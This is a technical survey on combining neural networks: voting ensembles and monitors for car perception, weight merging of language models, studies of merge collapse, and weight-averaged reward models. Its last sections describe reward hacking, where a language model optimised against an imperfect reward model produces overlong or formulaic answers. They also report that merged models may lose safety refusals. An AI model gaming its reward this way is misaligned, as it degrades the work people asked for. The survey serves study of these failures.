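combined angle = (θ₁/ε₁ + θ₂/ε₂ + θ₃/ε₃) / (1/ε₁ + 1/ε₂ + 1/ε₃)

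where θ is a network's steering angle and ε its past error. The voter also compares the angles in pairs. Suppose the networks give 5, 6 and 20 degrees and have equal past errors. The plain average is 10.3 degrees. If the usual deviations are only a few degrees, the voter recognizes the third network as the odd one out and steers at 5.5 degrees. If all three angles differ too much, it reports a double error.

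Wu and colleagues added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in lighting to recorded images. The combined system's typical error (root mean square error) was 40% lower than the average for the three networks. One network performed poorly in snow and another in fog. The third performed well in all conditions, but the combined system still outperformed it. These results are preliminary and come from recorded images. As with any voting method, if two networks make the same mistake, the voter discards the third network's correct output.

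In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues instead let a system withhold an answer. A small network classifies road signs, and a separate monitoring network estimates how likely each classification is to be right. If the estimate is too low, the image passes to a second network with its own monitor and, if that estimate is also too low, to a third. If the third estimate is too low as well, the system gives no answer, and the car can take a precaution such as slowing down.

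The table gives percentages of 12,630 test images.

| System | Right | Wrong | Refused or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| First network with its monitor | 52.7 | 5.6 | 41.7 |
| All three networks with monitors | 64.1 | 7.9 | 28.0 |

Most of the error reduction came from the first monitor, which caught 85% of the first network's mistakes but also rejected 16% of its correct answers. The other two networks mainly reduced refusals. When the system had to answer every time, three networks were right on 67.3% of images, only 4.8 percentage points more than a single network. The classifiers were very small and weak, so these percentages don't indicate what a modern car could achieve.

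### When only one network can run

The comparison with ensembles assumes that a car can run several networks in time. If each network takes 100 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres while one network runs and 4.2 metres while a single processor runs three in turn. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a late prediction can cause the same failures as a false one. Where the hardware allows only one network, the fair comparison is between a fused network and an ordinary single one. Neither provides disagreement or redundancy, so the choice depends on their errors and calibration.

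A developer can still run the parent networks outside the car, on recorded drives where time doesn't matter, and look for scenes on which they disagree. This finds gaps in the training data but can't warn of danger while the car is driving.

A monitor can supply part of that warning on the road. The road-sign experiment shows how much one can achieve, though its monitors were larger than the networks they supervised. CANARY, a method from Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, needs no additional network. For each image, it works as follows:

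1. Take the signals from the classifier's second-to-last layer and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most across the training images.
2. Measure how far the remainder is from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class.
3. Convert both this distance and the ordinary confidence into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
4. Combine the two percentiles with a weight chosen on validation images.

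Shin and Kim tested whether the combined score ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary confidence did. Across five image classifiers and many changes in conditions, it did at least as well in 382 of 385 tests. The gains were largest for classifiers whose confidence was a poor guide to correctness and for natural changes such as unusual photographs, but they could be very small for good classifiers. CANARY uses signals from the network it monitors, so a hardware fault can corrupt both. This makes it a weaker safeguard than a separate channel.

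Zhou and colleagues pair a large network with a much smaller one, which they call a sidekick. The system combines the two networks' logits, using weights chosen on validation data so that a poor sidekick has little influence. In one possible pair, the large network needs 15 billion operations per image and the small one 1.6 billion, so the sidekick adds about 11% to the computation. In tests that included model soups as well as ordinary networks, sidekicks that added 10–20% to the computation improved accuracy and made confidence a better guide to errors. Disagreement between a fused network and its sidekick could also serve as a warning in a car, although many of these warnings would come from the small network's mistakes.

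If there is time to run two large networks, a developer can combine fusion with an ensemble. Ramé and colleagues suggest, as future work, fusing several groups of networks, each with its own starting weights, and averaging the fused networks' predictions. With two groups of ten networks, the car would run two networks instead of 20 and could still detect when the two disagree.

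## Where the fused network fails although its parents succeed

A fused network can make errors that none of its parents makes. No published study appears to count these new errors directly, but some results allow estimates. New errors are rare when the parents were trained for the same task and their weights are close together, but very common when fusion goes badly wrong.

Parents that specialise in different tasks are harder to combine, and the fused network often loses much of at least one parent's skill. Researchers disagree about why, with some evidence pointing to the combination of tasks and some to how much fine-tuning changed the weights.

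### Limits on the number of new errors

The new-error rate is the share of test inputs that every parent gets right and the fused network gets wrong, whereas the negative flip rate of Yan and colleagues compares a network with a single predecessor. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* uses the term predictive churn for all changes in predictions when one network replaces another, including corrections and switches between wrong answers. According to this 2023 paper, even a single training run on a small dataset can't completely avoid negative flips from one pass through the data to the next. A few new errors would therefore not prove that averaging is at fault, because any small change to the weights might cause some.

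The closest thing to a count comes from Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, who worked with Laya, a language model of 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They fine-tuned it twice with different random seeds, averaged the two results equally and compared the answers to 1,065 test questions:

- The parents disagreed with each other on 8.3% of questions.
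- The fused network disagreed with the first parent on 4.2%.
- The fused network disagreed with the second parent on 4.7%.

The fused network made at most three new errors, meaning wrong answers to questions that both parents answered correctly. It disagrees with one parent on 4.2% of the test questions and with the other on 4.7%, a total of 8.9 percentage points. The parents disagree with each other on 8.3% of the questions, and on each of these the fused network must disagree with at least one of them. That leaves at most 0.6 points for questions on which the parents agree and the fused network gives a different answer. Each such question counts twice, once for each parent, so these questions, which include all the new errors, make up at most 0.3% of the test.

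Khan and colleagues fused all six pairs of networks from four seeds. On average, the parents disagreed on 9.5% of questions and the fused network differed from each parent on 5.2%, so the same calculation gives an average new-error rate of at most 0.45%. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The parents were unusually close, since fine-tuning had changed the weight vector by only 0.44% of its length. A language model generated both the questions and their labels.

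### Averaging an old network with its update

In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) trained a text classifier, then fine-tuned it on a larger dataset to get a new network. They fused the old and new networks by averaging their weights, with a coefficient chosen on validation data. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that are negative flips relative to the old network.

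| Data | Update | New network | Fused network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a voice assistant | More examples | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Banking questions | More examples | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| News topics | More examples | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | New classes | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Banking questions | New classes | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| News topics | New classes | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Fusion reduced negative flips in every row and lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points compared with the new network. Every new error is also a negative flip relative to the old network, so there can't be more new errors than the negative flips in the last column. There were probably far fewer, because the new network also makes many of the mistakes counted there. When the update only added examples, an ensemble of the two networks had a similar balance of accuracy and negative flips. An ensemble that averages probabilities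 can't make new errors, so this similarity suggests that the fused network made few.

The result depended on where the new network started. Schumann and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on the larger dataset starting from the original pretrained weights rather than from the old network. It ended up three times as far from the old network, with a high loss barrier between them. Although both networks started from the same pretrained weights, their averages were inaccurate unless nearly all of the average came from one parent.

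### When new errors must be common

A large loss of accuracy sets a lower limit on new errors. If two parents have accuracies a and b, they are both right on at least a + b − 100% of inputs. If the fused network has accuracy f, then

new-error rate ≥ a + b − 100% − f

In one of the fused CLIP pairs described earlier, the parents had 76.2% and 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and the fused network had 13.2%. The fused network must therefore have made new errors on at least 39.5% of the test images. For the pair whose fused network scored 30.4%, the minimum is 28.6%. The true rates were probably higher, because copies of the same network usually get many of the same images right. In the two-unit example of total failure, the fused network made a new error on every input except zero.

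An ordinary accuracy test easily detects failures like these, but smaller ones are harder to find. In the street-scene experiments, for example, the drop in average recall doesn't show whether the fused network missed pixels that both parents had found.

In *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026), the parents predict whether two pieces of program code do the same thing, and each was trained on a different collection of code. The fused network was right on 839 test cases from one collection and 1,758 from the other that both parents got wrong. In a yes-or-no task, averaging the probabilities of two wrong parents always gives a wrong answer, so the fused network must differ from an ensemble on more than 2,500 inputs. These differences were helpful, but a fused network can also differ from an ensemble by being wrong where both parents are right.

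### Ways to combine task vectors

When parents specialise in different tasks, the comparison should test whether the fused network keeps each parent's ability on that parent's own task. Few test inputs are ones that every parent gets right, because a network fine-tuned to recognise grammatical sentences, for example, may never have learned to detect duplicate questions.

The usual methods combine task vectors, the changes that fine-tuning made to the shared starting weights:

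- Simple averaging adds the mean of the task vectors to the starting weights.
- Task arithmetic adds their sum, multiplied by a number λ. With n parents, λ = 1/n gives the simple average and λ = 1 gives the full sum.
- TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, for example the top 20%. For each weight, it then determines whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign.
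- DARE sets a random share p of each task vector's changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected change stays the same. It then combines the task vectors with another method, such as averaging.

Suppose three parents have changed a weight by 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5. For the table, suppose also that all three changes are large enough for TIES to keep, and that DARE, with p = 0.5, happens to keep only the first.

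| Method | Calculation | Combined change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5) / 3 | 0.13 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.40 |
| TIES | (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 | 0.45 |
| DARE with averaging | (0.6 / 0.5) / 3 | 0.40 |

Khan and colleagues compared such methods on four specialised versions of Laya, trained respectively to cope with misleading option names, sort requests to a personnel department, ignore instructions hidden in the text, and handle long texts. They measured how much of each specialist's advantage over a general fine-tuned version survived fusion, and calculated the task vectors relative to that general version.

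| Method | Average share of the advantage kept | Change in general accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 52% | +1.7 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES, top 20% | 64% | +1.5 |
| Training on all the data together, two runs | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

DARE did not restore the performance lost in the full sum. Training one network on all the data worked best, which shows that a network of this size can learn all four skills together. The losses therefore came from how the networks were combined.

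The specialist most relevant to safety had learned to ignore hidden instructions. The published shares imply that it answered about 95% of 106 test questions correctly, compared with 87% for the general version. The simple average scored 91%. The full sum, which combined this skill with three others, scored 85%, so it was slightly less protected than the general version, although the difference is only two questions.

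### A worst case for every rule based on weights alone

*Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* (2025) proves that no merging method that uses only the weights can always succeed. For any such method and any two different linear models, there are two datasets such that each parent does well on its own dataset but the merged model does badly on both, even though some other linear model does well on both.

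In a small example of this failure, a classifier multiplies each of an input's two values by a weight and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. Parent A has weights (1, 0), parent B has weights (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 0.5). The correct answer for both inputs in the table is "yes".

| Weights | Sum for input (1, −3) | Sum for input (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 1 | −3 |
| B: (0, 1) | −3 | 1 |
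| Average: (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 |
| Another model: (−1, −1) | 2 | 2 |

If parent A's task contains only the first input and parent B's only the second, both parents are perfect, but the network with their averaged weights is always wrong. A merging rule that uses only the weights can't determine which inputs matter. The theorem proves only that such datasets exist, so experiments have to establish how often fusion fails in practice.

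### Merging collapse across eight language tasks

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested fusion on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They fine-tuned eight base models with between about 300 million and 14 billion parameters, once for each of eight tasks. For each base model they then merged all eight fine-tuned networks into one. They used five methods: simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. They measured the loss on each task as

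merging loss = (merged accuracy / parent's accuracy − 1) × 100%

For four of the methods, the average loss was between 13% and 35% for every base model. DARE did worse, with average losses from 21% to 66%. The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Parent | Simple average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
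| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

Under simple averaging, the network lost 75% of its accuracy on WNLI and less than 2% on SST-2. With this method, the smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models also lost more accuracy on WNLI than on any other task.

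All six tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. A score of 0% on SST-2 suggests that the network no longer produced valid answers, rather than that it misjudged the film reviews. The identical 63.2% on QQP suggests that the network gives the same answer to every pair of questions. If so, it has lost the skill completely, although its merging loss is only 28%. The WNLI percentages are all consistent with a test set of 71 examples, so each example changes the score by 1.4 points.

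Merging also reduced performance on other tasks. Cao and colleagues drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 adapters for Mistral-7B and merged the adapters in each group. Each adapter is a small set of weight changes that specialises the model in one task. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% on every task.

### Does the task or the method matter?

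Cao and colleagues conclude that whether a merge collapses depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method. In a statistical test of the GLUE results, the differences between tasks were very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between methods could be (p = 0.575).

The conclusion about tasks is well supported, but the one about methods is too strong. The test compares methods without controlling for differences between tasks, which are large enough to hide the effect of the method. For Llama3.2-3B, DARE lost 57% on average and the other methods between 17% and 22%. On CoLA in the table above, accuracy ranged from 82.5% to zero. A better summary is that some tasks do badly under every method, while others depend strongly on the method.

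Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B networks to find out what predicts collapse. They calculated four measures of conflict between the task vectors, such as the share of weights that two parents changed in opposite directions. They also measured the distance between the parents' hidden states, which are the signals in their last layer when they process the same inputs. Parents with more distant hidden states lost more, and the relation was statistically significant for every method except DARE. None of the four conflict measures was significantly related to the loss.

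In the merge of all eight tasks, WNLI and QQP were outliers in both hidden states and losses. With only eight tasks, these two have a large influence on the result. The similarity score is also relative, because the most distant pair in any group always gets zero. It can therefore rank the tasks within a group but can't show whether the whole group is safe to merge.

Cao and colleagues also used the score to improve a merge. In one group of adapters, they replaced the task with the poorest similarity score, which had lost 70.8% of its performance under TIES. The worst loss in the group fell to 17.8% with one replacement and 19.1% with another. This shows that the score can identify a problem task, but this task was already the one that had collapsed, so replacing it would probably have helped even without the score.

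### What the theorem proves

Cao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why hidden states matter. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two parents, averaged over inputs as a root mean square, and let d be the number of signals in the layer. The distortion of a merged network is the mean squared distance between its hidden states and those of the parent farthest from it. The theorem gives two bounds:

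- Some weighted average of the parents has a distortion of at most Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)).
- Every merged network has a distortion of at least Δ²/4.

The paper's introduction presents the first expression as a lower bound on the distortion of any averaging method, but according to the theorem, it is a distortion that a merge can achieve. For large d, the first expression is close to Δ²/2, twice the actual lower bound. With two parents, a hidden state exactly halfway between theirs is Δ/2 from each, so its distortion is Δ²/4, which would be impossible if the introduction's version were correct.

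The theorem also gives Δ²/4 as the minimum distortion that a merge can attain, which isn't true in general. If three parents are all Δ apart, the best merge is at the centre of the equilateral triangle they form. The centre is Δ/√3 from each parent, so the distortion is Δ²/3. For eight parents that are all Δ apart, the minimum is 7Δ²/16, or about 0.44Δ².

The proof of the first bound has a more serious gap. It assumes that every weighted average of the parents has the same low loss, and concludes that the hidden states of the averaged network are the average of the parents' hidden states, which doesn't follow. In the earlier example of a unit with weights of 1 and −1, the fused signal was 0 although the parents' signals averaged 1. If the next layer ignores that unit, every weighted average has the same loss, but the unit's signal doesn't change linearly.

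The assumption is also an odd basis for explaining collapse, because if every average of the parents had a low loss on all the parents' tasks, no average would collapse.

The second bound is correct, but it isn't specific to merging. By the triangle inequality, if two parents are a distance Δ apart, no network can be closer than Δ/2 to both, including one trained on all the tasks together. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, networks trained that way kept all of the specialists' advantages on average, so a network can differ from its parents internally and still do their tasks well. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a limit on which tasks can be merged, and the case for hidden states rests on the measured correlations.

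### The interference score

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, predict collapse from the weights alone. For each weight they calculate the interference, which is the variance of the parents' changes:

interference = average of the squared changes − square of the average change

If two parents change a weight by 0.03 and −0.01, the average squared change is 0.0005 and the average change is 0.01, so the interference is 0.0005 − 0.0001 = 0.0004. If both change it by 0.03, the interference is zero. The score for a merge of K parents is

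interference score = c × √(mean interference / K)

where c is a number that multiplies the average task vector before it is added to the base model. By default c = 1/K, so a merge of two parents applies only half of the average. If every weight looked like the first example, the score would be 0.5 × √(0.0004 / 2) = 0.0071.

The method shrinks all the task vectors to the length of the shortest one before averaging them. It merges only the feed-forward layers, which process each word's signals separately, and leaves the rest of the base model unchanged.

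Lee and colleagues call a merge destructive if its average accuracy on six general tests falls more than 10 points below the base model, or if its predictions of ordinary text become very poor. After measuring nine merges, they set a threshold of 0.0019. Together with later ones, they report 22 merges from four model families:

| Outcome | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
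| Destructive | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 15 |

The researchers predicted 14 outcomes before evaluating the merges, and 12 predictions were correct. Always predicting "harmless" would have been correct for nine. All seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models, so the score's ability to detect collapse in other model families is untested.

One of the two missed cases was a merge of a programming model with the instruction-following version of the same model. It lost almost 29 points compared with the base model, yet its score was only a tenth of the threshold. Such parents have probably moved far from the base model in nearly the same direction, which gives low interference. Two simpler measures in the paper's appendix, based on the size of the parents' changes or of their average, separated all 22 merges correctly. Disagreement between the parents may therefore matter less than how far the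 merge moves the base model. Lee and colleagues did not use these simpler measures to make predictions in advance, so the measures still need a separate test.

### What repairing a merge restores

For merges above the threshold, Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM:

1. Shrink the task vectors to equal length and average them.
2. For each layer, multiply the square root of its mean interference by √(2 ln n), where n is the number of weights being merged in the layer. This gives a cutoff.
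3. Set every averaged change smaller than the cutoff to zero, and reduce the others by the cutoff.
4. If fewer than 0.1% of the changes in a weight matrix survive, lower the cutoff until the largest 0.1% do.
5. If less than a tenth of the total interference comes from opposing signs, skip the cutoff and use the plain average.
6. Multiply the result by c and add it to the base model.

A layer with 100 million weights has a cutoff of about six times its typical interference, so almost nothing survives. The main experiment merged mathematics and programming versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Step 4 determined the cutoff in every layer, and the resulting change had only 2.2% of the length of the plain average.

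On the six general tests, the base model scored 68.0%, the plain average 49.5% and PRISM 67.8%. All five destructive merges above the threshold recovered to within about half a point of the base model. The two below the threshold did not recover, because step 5 leaves them as plain averages.

"Repair" here means undoing the damage, not preserving the parents' skills. The table gives percent accuracy on two mathematics and two programming tests.

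| Test | Better parent | Base model | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.8 | 83.8 | 23.0 | 82.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 53.6 | 38.2 | 5.8 | 30.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.8 | 56.7 | 13.4 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.4 | 63.8 | 27.4 | 62.8 |

The repaired network scored below the base model on all four tests, so a developer would have done better not to merge. By Cao and colleagues' measure, it still had a merging loss of 44% on MATH-500. In a second programming evaluation with different prompts, PRISM scored slightly higher than the base model on HumanEval, at 65.9% compared with 62.8%.

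Lee and colleagues also tested a much simpler repair, which shortens the plain average to the same length as PRISM's change. It scored 68.1% on the six general tests, so most of the recovery comes from making the change very small. PRISM's choice of weights helped only in the second programming evaluation, where the simpler repair scored slightly below the base model.

### Why the two explanations differ

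Cao and colleagues report that conflict between weights doesn't predict collapse, while Lee and colleagues predict it from weights alone. These results are less contradictory than they seem because Lee and colleagues' interference score depends on the length of the task vectors. If every task vector becomes ten times longer, the score becomes ten times larger, while Cao and colleagues' four measures of weight conflict, which are ratios and angles, stay the same. Lee and colleagues also tested measures that ignore length, such as the share of interference due to opposing signs, and found that harmless merges often had higher values than destructive ones. Both studies thus suggest that conflicting signs predict collapse poorly.

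The geometry of task vectors offers one reason. Among the weights that two specialists have both changed, the share that moved in the same direction mostly reflects noise rather than cooperation. In the Laya experiments this share was 66.5%, but Khan and colleagues calculated that it would be about 65% even without cooperation, because the researchers measured both specialists from the same general version. They estimate that only about 3% of the squared length of one specialist's task vector reflected what it had learned, and that the rest was noise from the training run.

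The studies also measure different failures. Cao and colleagues compare the merged network with each specialist on that specialist's own task, while Lee and colleagues compare it with the base model on general tests. A network that loses its ability to do WNLI but answers general questions as well as before would count as collapsed under the first definition but harmless under the second. Lee and colleagues call a merge of eight specialists harmless because it scored 68.0% on the general tests, against 68.1% for the base model, but these scores don't show whether it kept any of the eight skills.

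The two studies also merged different kinds of parents. Cao and colleagues merged up to eight models fine-tuned on narrow tasks. The destructive merges in Lee and colleagues' study each combined two parents, and most of these parents had changed much more through long additional training on mathematics or program code.

One experiment does challenge the view that the tasks decide the outcome. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B further, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts, and merged them at two points:

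| Training of each parent | Interference score | Base model | Merged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion tokens (words or parts of words) | 0.0007 | 56.1% | 55.4% |
| Another billion at five times the learning rate | 0.0052 | 56.1% | 35.8% |

Both parents improved on their own material between the two merges, yet the first merge was harmless and the second was destructive. The subjects were the same both times, so their combination can't fully explain the failure. The parents' hidden states may also have moved apart, but Lee and colleagues don't report those distances.

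Experiments that vary one factor at a time could settle the question. Researchers could calculate the interference score for the GLUE networks, or shorten the task vectors of a badly matched pair and check whether the lost skill returns. Until then, a developer can use both measures, since neither takes much computation. Cao and colleagues compared hidden states on five examples per task, and the interference score takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with seven billion parameters. Song and Zheng recommend checking hidden states first and treating conflicts between weights as a secondary sign. They add that the best predictor depends on the merging method.

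### Testing one skill at a time

A fused network's average score can rise while one of its skills gets worse. In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) made small random changes to language models and selected the version that did best on each of seven tasks. They then averaged these specialists in pairs, in 525 cases covering five models. The mean gain over the base model was 0.36 points, but both tasks improved in only 26.9% of cases, and at least one task fell below the base model in 57.9%.

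Screening helped but didn't prevent every failure. Ji and colleagues tested candidates on both tasks, chose pairs whose changes overlapped little, and rejected every merge that didn't improve both tasks on validation data. On new test data, both tasks improved in 53.1% of cases, and at least one got worse in 17.1%. In another 13.0%, no merge passed validation and the method returned the base model.

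These specialists were close to the base model, so closeness alone doesn't guarantee success. Neither do task vectors at right angles, which are commonly taken as a sign that two changes don't interfere. Suppose the first change lowers the loss on task A by 1 and raises it on task B by 2, while the second lowers the loss on B by 1 and raises it on A by 2. Even if the effects add up, applying both changes in full raises the loss on each task by 1. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist for arbitrarily small changes.

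Testing each skill separately can also miss failures on inputs that need several skills at once. If a network handles pedestrians correctly in 90% of daylight images and cars correctly in 90% of night images, neither figure measures how well it recognises pedestrians at night. Song and Zheng describe a 2024 study that tested merged models on combinations of abilities that none of the parents had shown together. In these tests, the advantages reported for many merging methods became much smaller or disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that their general tests don't measure safety behaviour, so a network could stop refusing dangerous requests after a merge that counts as harmless.

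*Will it Merge?* (2026) uses a more detailed test that tracks individual facts. The researchers asked a language model 1,931 questions, set aside the 1,107 it could already answer, and fine-tuned it on texts about the other 824. The model learned the answers to 639 of these, so the researchers could check each one separately after a merge.

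## Averaged reward models and the safety training of merged language models

Developers can fuse the weights of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The averaged model is harder to exploit than a single reward model, but averaging doesn't remove biases that all the parents learned from the same data. Developers also fuse language models themselves, and the result sometimes answers harmful requests that one parent, or even every parent, would refuse. Whether this happens depends so much on the parents that developers have to test the fused model itself.

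### What a reward model does

Language models learn to give helpful and harmless answers partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, or another language model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises

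loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

where σ, the logistic function, turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability of the correct choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the wrong way round, the loss is 2.13.

There are two common ways to use the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the language model's own weights to maximise

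score − β × distance from the starting model

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. A larger β keeps the model closer to its start.

### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want, so reinforcement learning from human feedback is open to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines this as optimisation towards answers with a high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true value. For example, if a reward model has learned that longer summaries tend to be better, training against it can produce summaries that are far too long.

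*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) names two main causes. One is distribution shift. The reward model learned from a fixed set of answers, but the language model changes during training and produces answers less and less like them. The other is inconsistent labels. Tired or hurried labellers fall back on simple criteria such as length or politeness, and they often disagree. Labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons.

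### How WARM fuses reward models

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. It applies the recipe of diverse weight averaging to reward models:

1. Take a language model already fine-tuned on good example answers, add a final layer that outputs a score, and train only that layer at first.
2. Make several copies and fine-tune each one on the same comparisons, with a different order of examples and slightly different learning rates and dropout (the share of units switched off at random during training).
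3. Average the copies' weights equally.

The first step gives all the parents the same partly trained final layer. In the earlier image experiments, giving each parent its own random final layer harmed the fused network. For more variety, the parents can start from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run. Averaging snapshots of a single reward-model run worked less well, because early snapshots were inaccurate and late ones were too similar to each other.

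The experiments used a standard task, summarising Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, labelled the comparisons used to train and test reward models much smaller than itself. Ramé and colleagues tested pairs of these reward models on 92,000 comparisons of summaries written by models that had not supplied the training data. A fused pair and an ensemble of the same two parents were about equally accurate, which supports premise 3 for reward models. However, nearly all the accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%, so fusing two parents gained less than one percentage point.

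### Why averaging should reduce memorised errors

When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the fused reward model's predictions matched fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble's did, so it had memorised fewer errors. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training examples, but more accurate on summaries from new models.

Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer picks out features of the answer, and the second gives each feature a weight in the score. Each run learns a given feature with probability p, and a run that learns it uses it in both layers. An ensemble of very many runs gives the feature a strength proportional to p. In the fused network, averaging scales both the first layer's signal and the second layer's weight by p, so the strength is proportional to p².

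| Share of runs that learn the feature | Strength in the ensemble | Strength in the fused network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In this example, the common feature in the second row is nine times as strong as the rare one in the ensemble, but 81 times as strong in the fused network. The reasoning is that separate runs memorise different wrong labels, using features that few other runs learn, whereas most runs learn the features that distinguish good answers. With more layers, the ratio is raised to a higher power. The fused outputs of the very wide networks studied by Ito and colleagues shrink for the same reason.

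The derivation assumes that features don't overlap and that each run learns a feature either fully or not at all. In the experiment, each parent model agreed with nearly half of the swapped labels, and the fused model's agreement was only a few percentage points lower. A model that had memorised none of the swapped labels would probably agree with about 23% of them, because accuracy on new comparisons of the kind seen in training was about 77%. Averaging two reward models therefore left most of the memorisation in place, though averaging more of them should remove more.

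Some rare features are useful. If only one run in ten learns to recognise an unusual kind of dangerous advice, the same formula predicts that fusion will almost erase that feature.

### Results in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

A reward model is best tested by the quality of the answers it selects or trains a model to give. Ramé and colleagues measured that quality with a larger, differently pretrained reward model and with PaLM-L as a judge.

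Best-of-N sampling drew up to 1,000 summaries for each post. The summaries that WARM chose beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. No other selection method won more than half of its comparisons against a fusion of six reward models.

During reinforcement learning, the score from the larger reward model rose and then collapsed, as is typical of reward hacking. Fusing more reward models delayed the collapse. A language model trained against a fusion of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. Fusing ten delayed the collapse further but didn't improve the best result, perhaps because the four additional models were individually less accurate.

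Resistance to hacking also lowered the best value of the penalty β. The fused reward model remained reliable further from the starting point, so the language model could move further before its answers got worse.

Two features of the design limit these results. The ensemble had only two members because of cost, so the fusions of six and ten have no ensemble of equal size to compare with. WARM also did better in the fair comparison, with two members each. More seriously, PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the 79.4% measures how well the language model learned to match PaLM-L's preferences. If PaLM-L prefers some irrelevant feature, the test counts that feature as quality.

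### The variety that fusion can't use

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much an ensemble of reward models gains from different kinds of variety among its members. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

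The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For the largest size on the Reddit task, the average was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged on new answers, especially when their pretraining differed. Two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. When one reward model picked an answer, others with the same pretraining also tended to overrate it, while those with different pretraining gave it a much lower score. Using larger models didn't close this gap.

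Ensembles of five reward models resisted reward hacking better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. Plain weight averaging, however, works only for models that share pretraining. Reward models with different pretraining start fine-tuning from independent weights, and averaging them would normally ruin them. WARM can therefore imitate only the weaker kind of ensemble.

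As with image classifiers, fusing reward models also discards information about where they disagree. Suppose three reward models score an answer 2, 2 and −1, for a mean of 1. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which gives −0.41 here, so that a disputed answer is unlikely to be chosen. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge both limitations of fusion but cite evidence that averaging the scores often works about as well as more cautious rules.

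The main argument for fusing reward models, as for fusing networks in cars, is that running one network takes less computation than running several. But a reward model runs only during training or selection, so it doesn't have to respond within a few milliseconds. Some ensembles also reduce computation by sharing one network. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have given the shared network either several final layers or several small sets of additional weights, and the second design resisted reward hacking better. The members of these ensembles still share their pretraining, but each produces a separate score.

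### Biases that every parent shares

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining didn't stop reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, and those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All the reward models in an ensemble made similar mistakes, so combining them changed little.

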